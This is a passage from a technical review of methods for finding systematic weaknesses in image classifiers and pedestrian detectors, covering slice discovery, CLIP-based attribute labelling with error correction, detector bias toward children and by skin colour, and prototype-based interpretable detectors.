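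In one test, Jain and colleagues trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on data in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that SVM-FD flagged as likely errors. In another test, they took 20 categories with five subclasses each and made one subclass rare in each category, such as beavers among aquatic mammals. The top caption named the rare subclass in 80% of categories. This was easier than Domino's task, because the caption list held only the five subclasses, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. SVM-FD finds only one direction per class, so if a detector missed both people in dark clothes and people behind parked cars, the method might find only the more common problem, or a blend of the two.

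Both groups had reasons for not using the tested network's own latent space. Jain and colleagues argue that a network may memorise its few training images of old women, and so place new ones elsewhere in that space. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared CLIP embeddings with the network's own last layer on natural images, counting how many of a slice's ten most typical images belonged to the planted weakness. With trained networks, CLIP did better by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller when the weakness came from a misleading correlation, probably because a network that relies on a feature also has to represent it. CLIP therefore seems better at grouping images in ways people recognise, but the network's own layers are more competitive when the errors come from something the network has learned to use.

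### Faces with known attributes

A dataset with many labelled attributes lets researchers compare the slices with named properties. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used CelebA, which contains 202,599 pictures of celebrities' faces with labels for 40 attributes. The test was whether a standard image classifier would recognise each picture as a person. It failed on about 6%, often labelling the picture as an object instead.

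Using the true labels, the researchers searched combinations of up to two attributes for the weakest slices. The five weakest all consisted of people wearing hats. Women in hats had the highest error rate, at 69%, followed by people in hats without a beard, young people in hats, people in hats without a goatee, and people in hats who were not bald.

They then compared these slices with the top slice from each discovery method, using the Jaccard overlap. For two sets A and B, this is the number of images in both divided by the number in at least one:

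J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is the same calculation as intersection over union for boxes, applied to sets of images. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0.

| Method | Images in top slice | Error rate | Jaccard overlap with the five worst annotated slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 0.62 | 0.13 to 0.24 |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 0.92 | 0.31 to 0.32 |
| SVM-FD | 2,642 | 0.43 | 0.11 to 0.16 |

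All three methods found slices with far more errors than average, but the overlaps look poor. Gannamaneni and colleagues found Domino's descriptions too generic to show what was special about a slice. Domino's top slice contained 64% of all the classifier's errors, which suggests that it mixed many kinds of failure. Spotlight offers no description, and the researchers found it hard to say what set each top slice apart when they compared sample images from it with samples from the rest of the data. SVM-FD did better because its caption mentioned hats.

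The overlaps are better than they look, however, because the Jaccard score also penalises differences in size. A slice of 100 images that lies entirely inside a slice of 400 scores only 0.25. Spotlight's slice has 4,050 images and the slice of people in hats who are not bald has 9,795, so the highest possible score is 0.41. The actual score of 0.31 means that they share about 3,280 images. About four-fifths of Spotlight's slice is therefore people in hats, compared with roughly one in 20 in the whole dataset. The same calculation gives about 36% for Domino's slice. Spotlight had largely found the known weakness, even if this was hard to tell from a handful of pictures. The five comparisons are also far from independent, because the five annotated slices contain many of the same people.

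Gannamaneni and colleagues also had a stake in the result, since they propose a rival method that starts from a list of attributes. When a slice matches none of the annotated combinations, its images may still share a real weakness tied to an attribute missing from the list, such as an unusual background. Their method could never find such a weakness, as they acknowledge. A mismatch with the listed attributes therefore doesn't show that a slice is meaningless.

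### When people supply the words

A description is useful to an engineer only if the network also does badly on other images that fit it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students. The researchers trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object, including trains, giraffes and broccoli. For each kind, they took four slices from Domino, four from another method, PlaneSpot, and four random sets of failures, making 60 sets in total. For each set, three of the students looked at the top 20 images and described in their own words where the network fails, giving 180 descriptions.

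To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to search for images that might fit it, confirmed up to 40 matches by hand, and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted the description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than on images of the object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the descriptions.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
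|---|---|---|
| Random failures | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's improvement over random failures is statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's could be due to chance. The students rated slices from both methods as easier to describe than random failures, although about half of the descriptions they based on PlaneSpot's slices were wrong.

The study's most important result for safety work is that descriptions that fitted the images well were no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the descriptions based on the two methods. The students also disagreed with each other. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza, and all three gave different descriptions for 30%. In the earlier study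 of SAFE clusters, doctoral students did better, but they only had to pick the common feature from a list.

A description can fit nearly every image in a slice and still be wrong about where the network fails. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors may return only the other 10%. Every picture in the slice then shows a zebra with a person and is misclassified, so it seems obvious that the network fails on zebras with people. This is the base-rate problem again. Searching the correctly classified images as well does not solve it if the method leaves most of them out of the slice.

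Johnson's 20-point threshold is also stricter than some safety purposes need. If a detector misses 2% of all pedestrians and 12% of those with umbrellas, the sixfold difference matters, but a description that mentions umbrellas would count as incorrect because the gap is only 10 points. The researchers also left 44 descriptions unchecked because they found fewer than 15 matching images for each. This is a concern because engineers most need checks on rare situations.

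Nobody has a complete list of a network's weaknesses on real photographs, so it is also impossible to count how many a method has missed. Plumb and colleagues therefore created networks whose weaknesses they knew. They generated pictures of simple shapes, deliberately mislabelled certain combinations, such as pictures containing both a square and a circle, and trained each network to recognise whether a square was present. They made 100 set-ups, each with one to three of these blind spots. The networks were about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and almost always wrong inside them.

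With the true blind spots known, the precision of a found slice F for a blind spot B is

|F ∩ B| / |F|

If this is high enough, the slice belongs to the blind spot. Several slices can jointly cover one blind spot, as "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" cover zebras. The discovery rate is the share of blind spots covered well enough, and the false discovery rate is the share of found slices that belong to no blind spot. Plumb and colleagues found that the methods' performance depended on how many blind spots a network had and which features defined them. Their own method, PlaneSpot, reduces the network's last layer to two dimensions and clusters the result. It matched or beat the others in many cases. Yet in Johnson's later study, PlaneSpot's slices did not help people significantly more than random failures did. Recovering planted weaknesses in simple shapes therefore doesn't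 guarantee that people will draw the right conclusion from photographs.

### When a model supplies the words

Newer methods use vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, to do more of the describing. This saves a lot of time, but the answers still need checking. *Beyond Benchmarks* clusters embeddings after subtracting each class's average, then shows ten images from each cluster to GPT-5 mini and asks for five words that describe what they have in common. Its researchers, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, then checked some of the words by hand.

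On 887 pictures of dogs, the method found nine clusters, with descriptions such as "snow" and "indoor, lying", but 53% of the pictures did not belong to any cluster. The words checked by hand were right for 79% to 100% of the images in a cluster. The weakest cluster, described with words such as "cluttered backgrounds" and "low resolution/blur", had an accuracy of 71%, compared with 90% overall. It contained only 14 pictures, four of which were errors. If the true error rate were 10%, about 4% of groups of that size would have four or more errors by chance, and having nine clusters makes it more likely that at least one would. The check by hand shows that the words describe the pictures, but Johnson's results give little reason to treat an accurate description as evidence of a weakness.

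The descriptions were much less useful for military vehicles. The 289 images were cropped from three videos, and the clusters mostly followed the videos they came from. One cluster came almost entirely from a low-quality video, and the classifier was right on only 44% of it. Its description was "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", which could apply to nearly any picture and doesn't mention the low quality. Frames from a car's camera might well cluster by video too, because consecutive frames show the same street, weather and light.

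Other researchers have adapted slice discovery to object detectors, which may miss one person in an image while finding many others. Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *VISLIX*, embed each detected or missed object together with a surrounding area twice the size of its box. The surroundings can matter, as when a car detector mistook three barrels in a motorcycle's sidecar for a car. A tight crop would show only the barrels. VISLIX first clusters the misses and false alarms, then adds any correct detections close to a cluster to estimate how often the detector succeeds on similar objects.

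VISLIX uses two models to describe a cluster. One answers questions about each object and its surroundings. The other, a language model, asks up to ten follow-up questions, suggests why the detector failed, and combines the suggestions into a single explanation. The models have access to the picture but not to the detector's internal calculations, so their explanation is an educated guess. An expert then checks the results and can correct the slices and the text, or define a new slice in words and see how the detector performs on it. Johnson and colleagues recommend a similar real-time check, but they would also show the expert images that contradict the description.

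Zhang and colleagues reverse the order in GH-ESD by writing the descriptions first. A language model proposes situations that might cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", partly from general knowledge and partly from captions of the test images. A vision-language model then answers whether each object fits the description. The method turns the scores z that this model gives to "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1:

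c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the description matches a real weakness, errors should become more common as c rises. GH-ESD takes the objects with c above 0.5, sorts them by c, and fits a straight line to errors against c in a sliding window. It keeps the description if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. In one example, it rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend.

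This tests the description itself statistically, which the older methods don't do, but the steepest-slope rule is easy to satisfy by accident. A window may hold as few as five objects. If their scores are 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector misses only the last one, the slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which had almost the same overall accuracy (0.78, compared with 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1). This stricter version seems better for a safety argument.

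To evaluate the method, three senior researchers defined 21 kinds of detection error in street scenes, everyday photographs and pictures of faces. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these definitions and to a parallel set for segmentation errors. On average, 73% of the ten objects that GH-ESD ranked highest for each kind of detection error were examples of it, compared with 63% for the best rival method. For missed objects alone, the figures were 79% and 72%. GH-ESD's 102 descriptions covered 90% of the researchers' kinds of error, and 74% of the descriptions matched one of those kinds, though another language model judged the matches.

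To keep unknown weaknesses from confusing the evaluation, the researchers replaced every error outside the defined slices with the correct answer, which makes the task easier than real testing. Those scattered errors could make a false description look true, so the benchmark may understate how often GH-ESD would accept a false description on a real detector. The check also depends on the vision-language model interpreting the description correctly. If the model answers "yes" to "pedestrian with an umbrella" whenever it is raining, errors might rise with c because of the rain, and the check would confirm the wrong description.

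A final approach ties the words to the tested network's own calculation. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, work with concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts and then use only those predictions to choose a class. CB-SLICE takes the failing images and groups them by their concept predictions. It minimises

L = L_mixture + λ(L_true + L_pred)

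The first term is low when the images form compact clusters in the space of concept scores. The other two are low when the images in a cluster have the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts, so each cluster should contain one kind of mistake.

Because the concepts feed directly into the class prediction, the researchers can change one and see how the output changes. Before clustering, they use this to select the concepts that most affect the output. They also use it to find the concepts that most affect whether an image belongs to a cluster. In one cluster, the network had mistaken land birds for waterbirds, and one of the concepts it got wrong was "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. A watery background, the usual explanation for such errors, could not account for them alone, because the network correctly classified about 80% of land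 birds on water.

CB-SLICE also did well at recovering known weaknesses. On CelebA, for a network that predicted a person's sex, 92% of the ten most typical images in its matching slices belonged to the known weak groups, compared with 63% for Domino. Across the whole slices, the shares fell to 66% and 45%. Spotlight scored zero on the same network, though it had the highest overlap in Gannamaneni's comparison. The two comparisons used different tasks and measures, so the ranking of these methods evidently depends a lot on the test.

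For slices that matched no known weakness, Konforti and colleagues judged the explanations only by looking at examples. CB-SLICE clusters only failures, so an engineer still has to check how often the network succeeds on images with the same concepts. It also needs training labels for all the relevant concepts. If glare on the lens causes a miss but glare is not a labelled concept, the method can report only the labelled concepts that the glare disturbed.

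## Can the analysis start from named properties instead?

An engineer can also accept CB-SLICE's restriction to labelled concepts from the start, by listing the properties that matter, labelling every pedestrian in the test set with them, and searching for the combinations on which the detector fails most. Each weak slice then has a name, such as "half-hidden people in dark clothes", so nobody has to guess what its images have in common. But accurate labels are hard to get. Street datasets rarely record anyone's age or clothing, and a model that fills in this information makes mistakes, which can hide a real weakness or make one appear where there is none.

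The Systematic Weakness Detector, which Gannamaneni and colleagues present alongside their CelebA comparison, follows this plan.

### Labelling people with CLIP

The list of properties comes from a description of the ODD. For street scenes, the researchers took five properties from an existing catalogue of pedestrian properties for automated driving: age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and whether the image of the person is blurry. Each has two values. They also used ten size classes, as well as occlusion, which the American driving dataset BDD100k already records. For RailSem19, a dataset of railway scenes, they added "construction worker".

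The method cuts each pedestrian out of the image, pads the crop to a square to keep its proportions, and computes its CLIP embedding. It also embeds a phrase for each value of a property, for example one for a young person and one for an adult, and assigns the value whose phrase embedding is closest to the crop's. The result is a table with one row per pedestrian, one column per property, and a column for whether the tested network failed on that person.

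Gannamaneni (2023), in *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta Data Generation in AD Datasets*, had already tried CLIP as a labeller for driving data. It did well on portrait photographs but worse on the people in Cityscapes, who may be in odd poses, badly lit or largely hidden. For the Weakness Detector, people checked 60 crops for each label in each dataset. This gave the precision of the label, which is the share of crops carrying it that deserve it:

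| Label | BDD100k | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Young | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Light skin | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Dark skin | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Blurry | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Not blurry | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

On RailSem19, more than half of the people whom CLIP called young were adults. In Cityscapes, it also missed most people in bright clothes, recognising only about 23% of them.

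These figures leave out the hardest cases, because the researchers removed pedestrians with small boxes before labelling. At low resolution, neither CLIP nor a person can judge age or gender reliably. Small pedestrians also tend to be far away, and networks fail on them so often that size would otherwise dominate the search. The filter makes sense for finding something new, but like any rule based on box size, it removes children more readily than adults. It can also remove someone close to the car who is mostly hidden behind a van.

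### Searching every pair

SliceLine, an existing algorithm for finding weak slices in tables, first examines each value on its own, such as "young", and then combinations, such as "young, dark clothes". Gannamaneni and colleagues stop at pairs, so n yes/no properties give 2n² slices. That makes 162 slices for nine properties and 800 for 20, compared with about a million full combinations of 20 properties. However, they may miss a weakness that appears only when three properties coincide.

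SliceLine ranks a slice S of the data D by

score = α · (e_S − e_D) / e_D − (1 − α) · (|D| − |S|) / |S|

where e_S and e_D are the error rates in the slice and in the whole dataset, and |S| and |D| are the numbers of people. The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small slices. The researchers set α to 0.95.

Suppose the average error rate is 5%. A slice with 10% of the people and an error rate of 15% scores 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 9 = 1.45. A slice with 1% of the people and an error rate of 30% scores 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 99 = −0.2. It ranks lower even though the network fails on its members twice as often. A slice that small needs more than six times the average error rate to get a positive score, and the search skips slices smaller than 1%. This scoring suits a developer who wants to remove as many errors as possible with a limited budget for new images, but it suits a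 safety argument less well because wheelchair users, for example, may make up far less than 1% of the pedestrians.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Wrong labels usually make a weakness look milder. Suppose CLIP labels some people "young" (C) and the rest "not young" (not C), and the precision of these labels is p and q. Let a be the network's true error rate on young people and b its true error rate on everyone else. If CLIP's mistakes have nothing to do with the network's, each labelled group is a simple mixture:

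p(e|C) = p·a + (1 − p)·b

p(e|not C) = (1 − q)·a + q·b

Solving for a, the true error rate p(e|S) on young people, gives

p(e|S) = [p(e|C)·q + p(e|not C)·(p − 1)] / (p + q − 1)

With p = 0.7, q = 0.95 and observed error rates of 0.20 for people labelled young and 0.05 for the others, the formula gives an error rate for young people of (0.190 − 0.015) / 0.65, or about 0.27. The observed rate of 0.20 is too low because 30% of the people labelled young are adults, on whom the network makes fewer errors.

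By the same algebra, the true gap between the two groups is the observed gap divided by p + q − 1. If this divisor is close to zero, the label gives almost no information about the property, and the division turns chance fluctuations into large effects. The method therefore discards slices whose divisor is too small. Its final output combines the slices found with and without the correction.

Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the correction on 200,000 synthetic rows with known weaknesses. With poor labels, the uncorrected search found only a few of the roughly 30 weak slices, while the merged list included most of them, along with some false ones. CelebA is a harder test because the labelling mistakes are CLIP's own, and the true labels are known. For the method's top seven slices, the uncorrected error rates were all too low, by 16 percentage points on average. The corrected rates were off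 by 10 points on average and were too high in six of the seven cases. The researchers consider overestimating the safer mistake, which is reasonable if readers don't treat the corrected rates as measurements.

The formula assumes that CLIP and the tested network make unrelated mistakes. The invented data satisfied this by design, but blur can cause errors in both models at once. In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 children and 9,000 adults, the detector misses 10% of the 800 children who appear sharply and 40% of the 200 who are blurred, so its true miss rate on children is 16%. CLIP labels every adult and every sharp child correctly but labels the blurred children as adults. The miss rate among people labelled young is therefore 10%, and the formula leaves it at 10% because every "young" label is right (p = 1). The blurred children, whom the detector misses most often, are counted in the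 much larger adult group, where they barely affect the average.

An exact version of the formula accounts for this problem with extra terms, which depend on how much the error rate differs between the correctly and wrongly labelled members of each group. The method leaves these terms out because measuring that difference takes a lot of human labelling, especially for combinations. However, the researchers' own experiments show that the terms are not always zero.

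### Weak slices on roads and railways

Gannamaneni and colleagues applied the method to three trained networks. Faster R-CNN, a successor of Fast R-CNN, draws boxes. SETR assigns a class to every pixel, and Panoptic-FCN does the same while also separating individual people. A pedestrian counted as an error if the network's result overlapped too little with the true outline or box. These are the slices with the highest corrected error rate among each network's top five:

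| Network and dataset | Average error | Worst slice | Error in the slice | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k | 6% | Occluded, not blurry | 22% | 14% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | Adults with dark skin | 10% | 9% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | 64% | Young, dark skin | 100% | 8% |

An engineer could act on any of these descriptions immediately, which was seldom true of the slices from Domino or Spotlight. But the numbers depend heavily on the correction, and some are doubtful given the label precisions.

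All five top slices on BDD100k include "not blurry", which is odd because one would expect a detector to do better on sharp pictures. The blur label is also the least reliable in that dataset. Its divisor is 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, so the correction multiplies the observed gap between sharp and blurry people by about five. With only 60 checked crops per label, the true divisor could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.36, which would put the right multiplier anywhere from three to 50. The occlusion label is more trustworthy because it comes from the dataset, but it was already known that occluded people are harder to detect.

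The 100% on RailSem19 is an artefact. It is reported as 46 percentage points above the average of 64%, which would make it 110%, so the correction apparently produced an impossible rate that the researchers or their software then capped. The divisors for "young" and "dark skin" on this dataset are 0.39 and 0.45, and for the pair the method in effect divides by their product, 0.18. The 87% error rate for young people alone is more reliable. Panoptic-FCN clearly does badly on nearly everyone in these scenes, and probably worse on the young.

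On Cityscapes, all five top slices include "dark skin", which on its own has a corrected error rate of 5.9%, four times the average. The divisor is a tolerable 0.50, but the assumption that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to SETR's looks doubtful. Suppose SETR fails on 1% of well-lit people of any skin colour and on 6% of people in shadow, and that CLIP labels light-skinned people in shadow as dark-skinned. With a precision of 0.55, the group labelled dark has an error rate of 0.55 × 1% + 0.45 × 6%, or about 3.3%, and the group labelled light has 1%. The formula gives a rate of about 5.3% for dark-skinned people, when the true rate is 1%. This example is invented, and SETR may well be weaker on dark-skinned people, but shadow alone could produce nearly the reported 5.9%.

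### Does the property cause the weakness?

Even with perfect labels, a weak slice may be named after a property that merely accompanies the cause of the weakness. Researchers at Fraunhofer IAIS, where the Weakness Detector comes from, had met this problem earlier. In 2021 they modified CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to automatically label every pedestrian it draws with details such as the distance from the car, the visible share of the body and which of the simulator's 3D characters it used. A segmentation network trained on the simulated images seemed to have weaknesses tied to particular characters and to skin colour.

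Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, asked whether the characters themselves were to blame. They had 24,424 simulated pedestrians and compared the two characters with the lowest average IoU, numbers 9 and 23, with the four best. For each pedestrian in the smaller group of a comparison, they found the most similar one in the other group by distance, visibility, number of pixels, box size and horizontal position. They dropped pairs that were too dissimilar and averaged the difference in IoU over the rest:

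| Compared with character | Character 9: raw gap | Character 9: matched gap | Character 23: raw gap | Character 23: matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 24 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 26 | 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Before matching, the network seemed equally weak on characters 9 and 23. Matching removed most of the gap for character 9, so that character had mainly been appearing in difficult situations. The network also did badly on character 4 in similar situations, with an average IoU of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for the rest of that character's pedestrians. More training images of character 9 would therefore have helped little. For character 23 the gap grew slightly, which suggests that something about the character itself causes the poor performance.

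Matching can't show what that something is, because each character has a fixed combination of body, clothes and skin. The study also left out every pedestrian the network missed completely (an IoU of zero), so its results cover only how well the network outlines people it has at least partly found.

Which properties to match on depends partly on the purpose of the analysis. If detectors miss children because children are small, matching them with adults of the same bounding-box size will make the gap in miss rates shrink or vanish. A developer can conclude from this that the detector needs work on small objects. But the detector still misses children more often on the road, so a safety argument should use the unmatched rate.

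Real photographs don't come with a simulator's records, and the analysis can't match on a property that is missing from the table. Another option is to change the photograph. *Exploiting CLIP Self-Consistency to Automate Image Augmentation for Safety Critical Scenarios* (Gannamaneni, 2024) uses image generators to put pedestrians with chosen attributes and poses into Cityscapes scenes. Filtering out unsuitable results improved the match between the pedestrians and the requested attributes by about 25%. If the filter relies on CLIP, however, it may miss the same things as the labels.

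### Children and dark-skinned pedestrians

Age and skin colour appear repeatedly in the Weakness Detector's results, and other researchers have studied both with human labels. There is strong evidence that detectors miss children more often than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that the best detectors of the time did clearly worse on children. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on four sets of street images, with 20,115 people whom annotators had labelled as children or adults. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. All eight had a significant gap, by day and by night. In daytime images, Faster R-CNN, one of the better detectors, missed 25% of children and 4.5% of adults, so it missed children at more than five times the rate.

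The gap persisted when the researchers discarded up to 80% of the adults, so the small number of children in the test data does not explain it. They attribute the gap to size, since children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they didn't compare children with adults of equal height in the image.

The evidence on skin colour has changed since 2023. The first version of the same study, titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported an average miss rate 7.5 percentage points higher for dark-skinned people. King's College London publicised that figure in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* and attributed it to training images that show mostly light-skinned people. In the revised version, the detectors miss 29.7% of dark-skinned and 30.2%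 of light-skinned pedestrians, a difference that is not significant.

The revision replaced the original gap of 7.5 points, nearly all of which came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. They missed about 35% of dark-skinned people in daytime images in the first version and about 4% in the revision. The results for the other six detectors hardly changed, and their average gap had been only about a quarter of a point.

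Skin colour may still matter in some cases. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested DETR, a general object detector, on photographs labelled with a ten-step scale of skin tones. With the same number of images for each tone, it detected lighter-skinned people more reliably by a measure of recall, but a second measure, based on its confidence, showed no significant difference. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* cites another study in which precision was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in poor light. The effect probably varies with the detector and the lighting.

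Li and colleagues also cast some doubt on the Cityscapes result. They chose not to label skin tone in CityPersons, which uses the Cityscapes images, because they found so few dark-skinned people there. Yet the "dark skin" slice contains 13% of the Cityscapes pedestrians that the Weakness Detector analysed. The two studies used different parts of the dataset and may draw the line between light and dark differently, but a slice this large still suggests that CLIP's label reflects more than skin tone. Before anyone uses this weakness in a safety argument, human annotators should label skin tone and lighting for the crops on which SETR failed and for a random sample of the rest.

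### What the list leaves out

The Weakness Detector's main limit is that it cannot find a weakness tied to a property that isn't on its list, such as pose. The road experiments therefore could not have shown that several detectors have a higher miss rate for people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* found this because its researchers had thought of pose and had a dataset of 194,909 pedestrians with 17 joints marked on each. They calculated the properties by rule instead of using a model to label them. For example, a leg counts as bent if the angle at the knee exceeds 12 degrees. These labels are easier to check than CLIP's, but someone has to mark the joints first.

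A property on the list can also be too coarse. In the same study, the detector ALFNet missed people whose left ankle was hidden more often than people whose left ankle was visible, by 32 percentage points at a confidence threshold of 0.5. For the left eye, the difference was 4 points. A column that records only "occluded: yes" combines these cases, so test images with many hidden faces would make the detector look better at handling occlusion than it is.

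If the list omits the real cause of an error, the search may report a listed property that correlates with it. Suppose a detector misses people with umbrellas, the list doesn't include umbrellas, and women in the test set carry them more often than men. The search may then report that the detector performs worse on women. The engineer would collect more images of women, which would do little to improve the detector.

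Lengthening the list helps, but each added pair of properties adds a chance that a slice looks weak by accident, and each new label needs checking. The approach hardly works for false alarms, because the list would have to describe everything a detector might mistake for a person. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore restrict the approach to missed or badly outlined pedestrians.

They also suggest that searching a latent space could complement their method if the search produced better descriptions. An engineer could first use the list to account for as many misses as possible, then search the latent space for regions where the detector still fails more often than the listed properties predict. If people can say what the pedestrians in such a region have in common, and new images confirm it, the engineer can add that property to the list.

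## Can a detector be built so that its latent space has assigned meanings?

A developer can also choose the meanings first and train the detector to arrange its latent space around them. Feifel and his co-authors have built pedestrian detectors that have one reference point in latent space for heads, another for legs and so on. In most of their tests, the points largely have their assigned meanings. But these meanings are body parts, and a safety engineer mostly needs names for the conditions in which the detector misses people.

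### Prototypes of a pedestrian

The detector with a 512 by 256 grid of latent vectors, which Feifel and colleagues introduced in 2021, is called CSPP, for center, scale and prototype prediction. An ordinary detector of this type multiplies each latent vector by learned weights to get a pedestrian score. CSPP instead compares the vector with one or four prototypes, which are points in the same latent space that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. For each cell of the grid, it

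1. measures the distance from the latent vector z to each prototype pₖ,
2. turns each distance into a similarity, which rises as the distance falls,
3. rescales the similarities by their mean and spread in the training data, and
4. adds them up with learned weights and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

Two extra loss terms shape the space. Feifel, whose Oldenburg thesis renames the method prototype-based pedestrian detection, writes them as

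L_cluster = (λ/K) · Σ minₖ ‖z − pₖ‖², summed over K pedestrian centres

L_separation = −(λ/M) · Σ minₖ ‖z − pₖ‖², summed over M background cells

The first term pulls each pedestrian's vector towards the nearest prototype, and the second pushes background vectors away from their nearest prototype. A third term stops the network from relying on a single prototype.

This ties the pedestrian score to the geometry of the space, so stretching one axis now changes the distances and therefore the scores. But rotating the space and the prototypes together leaves every distance the same, so the scores give meaning to points and the regions around them, not to individual dimensions.

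Nobody chose what each prototype should stand for, though. Feifel looked at the five pedestrians nearest to each of four prototypes and found it hard to say what distinguished the groups. In his plots, pedestrians and background also lie at nearly the same distance from the prototypes, between about 2.42 and 2.44. Rescaling enlarges this small difference enough to separate the two, but a pedestrian's vector is "close" to a prototype only in comparison with background vectors that are almost as close.

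The distances help to sort misses. When Feifel and colleagues plotted the latent vectors from 16 images, the misses and false alarms lay between the detected pedestrians and the background. Some misses can also lie close to a prototype, in which case the detector may have recognised a person but drawn a box of the wrong size. That error needs a different fix from a failure to recognise anyone.

### Vectors for body parts

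*Leveraging Interpretability* (2021) introduced a successor, concept-based pedestrian detection, which replaces the unnamed prototypes with one concept vector per body part. The version in Feifel's thesis has four vectors, for the head, torso, arm and leg. Training requires images in which every pedestrian pixel is labelled with a body part.

The probability that a cell shows body part l depends on the squared distance δ = ‖z − c_l‖² between its latent vector and the concept vector c_l:

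P = sigmoid( β · (m − δ)/s + η )

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the distances, β and η are learned, and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probability is exactly one half at the critical distance

δ* = m + ηs/β

Suppose m is 0.9, s is 0.3, β is 4 and η is −4 for legs. The critical distance is then 0.6. A cell at distance 0.3 counts as a leg with 98% probability, and one at 0.9 with 2%.

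The loss again has a part that pulls and a part that pushes:

L_cluster = (λ₁/N⁺) · Σ δ, summed over cells that show part l

L_separation = (λ₂/N⁻) · Σ [ψ(δ) · (δ′ − δ)]², summed over cells that don't

The safety margin δ′ is three times the critical distance, or 1.8 in the example. The weight ψ is 1 at the critical distance and shrinks to 0.0001 at the margin. A patch of road at distance 0.6 from the leg vector adds 1.2² = 1.44 to the sum, while one at distance 1.2 adds only 0.00004. Training therefore concentrates on the patches that the network could easily mistake for a leg. Feifel applies this term between body parts and also between body parts and background, where its weight is a hundred times larger.

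An engineer can check why the detector marked a patch as a leg, because the patch's latent vector must lie within the critical distance of the leg vector. But a separate, ordinary branch predicts the bounding box from the same latent space, and *Leveraging Interpretability* calls this prediction "non-interpretable". The only explicit link between the body parts and the box is a rule that discards any box containing no body-part pixels. This rule can remove a ghost detection but can't recover a missed person. The named body-part vectors therefore don't determine the pedestrian score, which in CSPP is determined by unnamed prototypes.

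### What the structure costs

On the "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, prototypes did not make a simplified detector less accurate. CSPP with four prototypes had a log-average miss rate of 13.8%, compared with 14.9% for a similarly simplified detector without prototypes. The full version of that detector, with refinements that CSPP lacked, reached 11.0%.

Feifel's thesis reports a larger benefit for clearly visible people in the foreground. Prototypes lowered their average miss rate from 2.2% to 0.9%, but raised the rate in the background from 5.1% to 6.9%. When only ghosts count as false alarms, the foreground rate fell from 1.16% to 0.16%. This last drop may depend heavily on how the evaluation software handles zero misses. The validation set has 416 clearly visible foreground pedestrians, so one miss is 0.24%, and the average can be 0.16% only if the detector missed nobody at one or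 more of the nine operating points. The average uses logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the software must have substituted a small number. If that number were one in ten billion, finding one last pedestrian at one operating point would divide the average by 6.6, which is nearly the whole reported improvement. Feifel also chose the final version of each network by its score on the validation images.

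For body parts, the fair baseline is a detector that learns from the same labels but predicts the parts with an ordinary branch. Feifel's thesis and an earlier paper, Feifel, Bonarens and Köster (2023), in *Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection Based on Semantic Concepts*, both make this comparison. These are the average miss rates in per cent; the foreground figures come from the thesis and the others from the paper:

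| Training images | Test images | Pedestrians counted | Ordinary branch | Concept vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Synthetic | Foreground | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Real | Real | Reasonable subset | 9.0 | 14.2 |
| Synthetic | Real | Foreground | 19.8 | 17.4 |
| Synthetic | Real | Reasonable subset | 36.4 | 41.0 |
| Synthetic, with an extra network module | Real | Reasonable subset | 35.6 | 34.0 |

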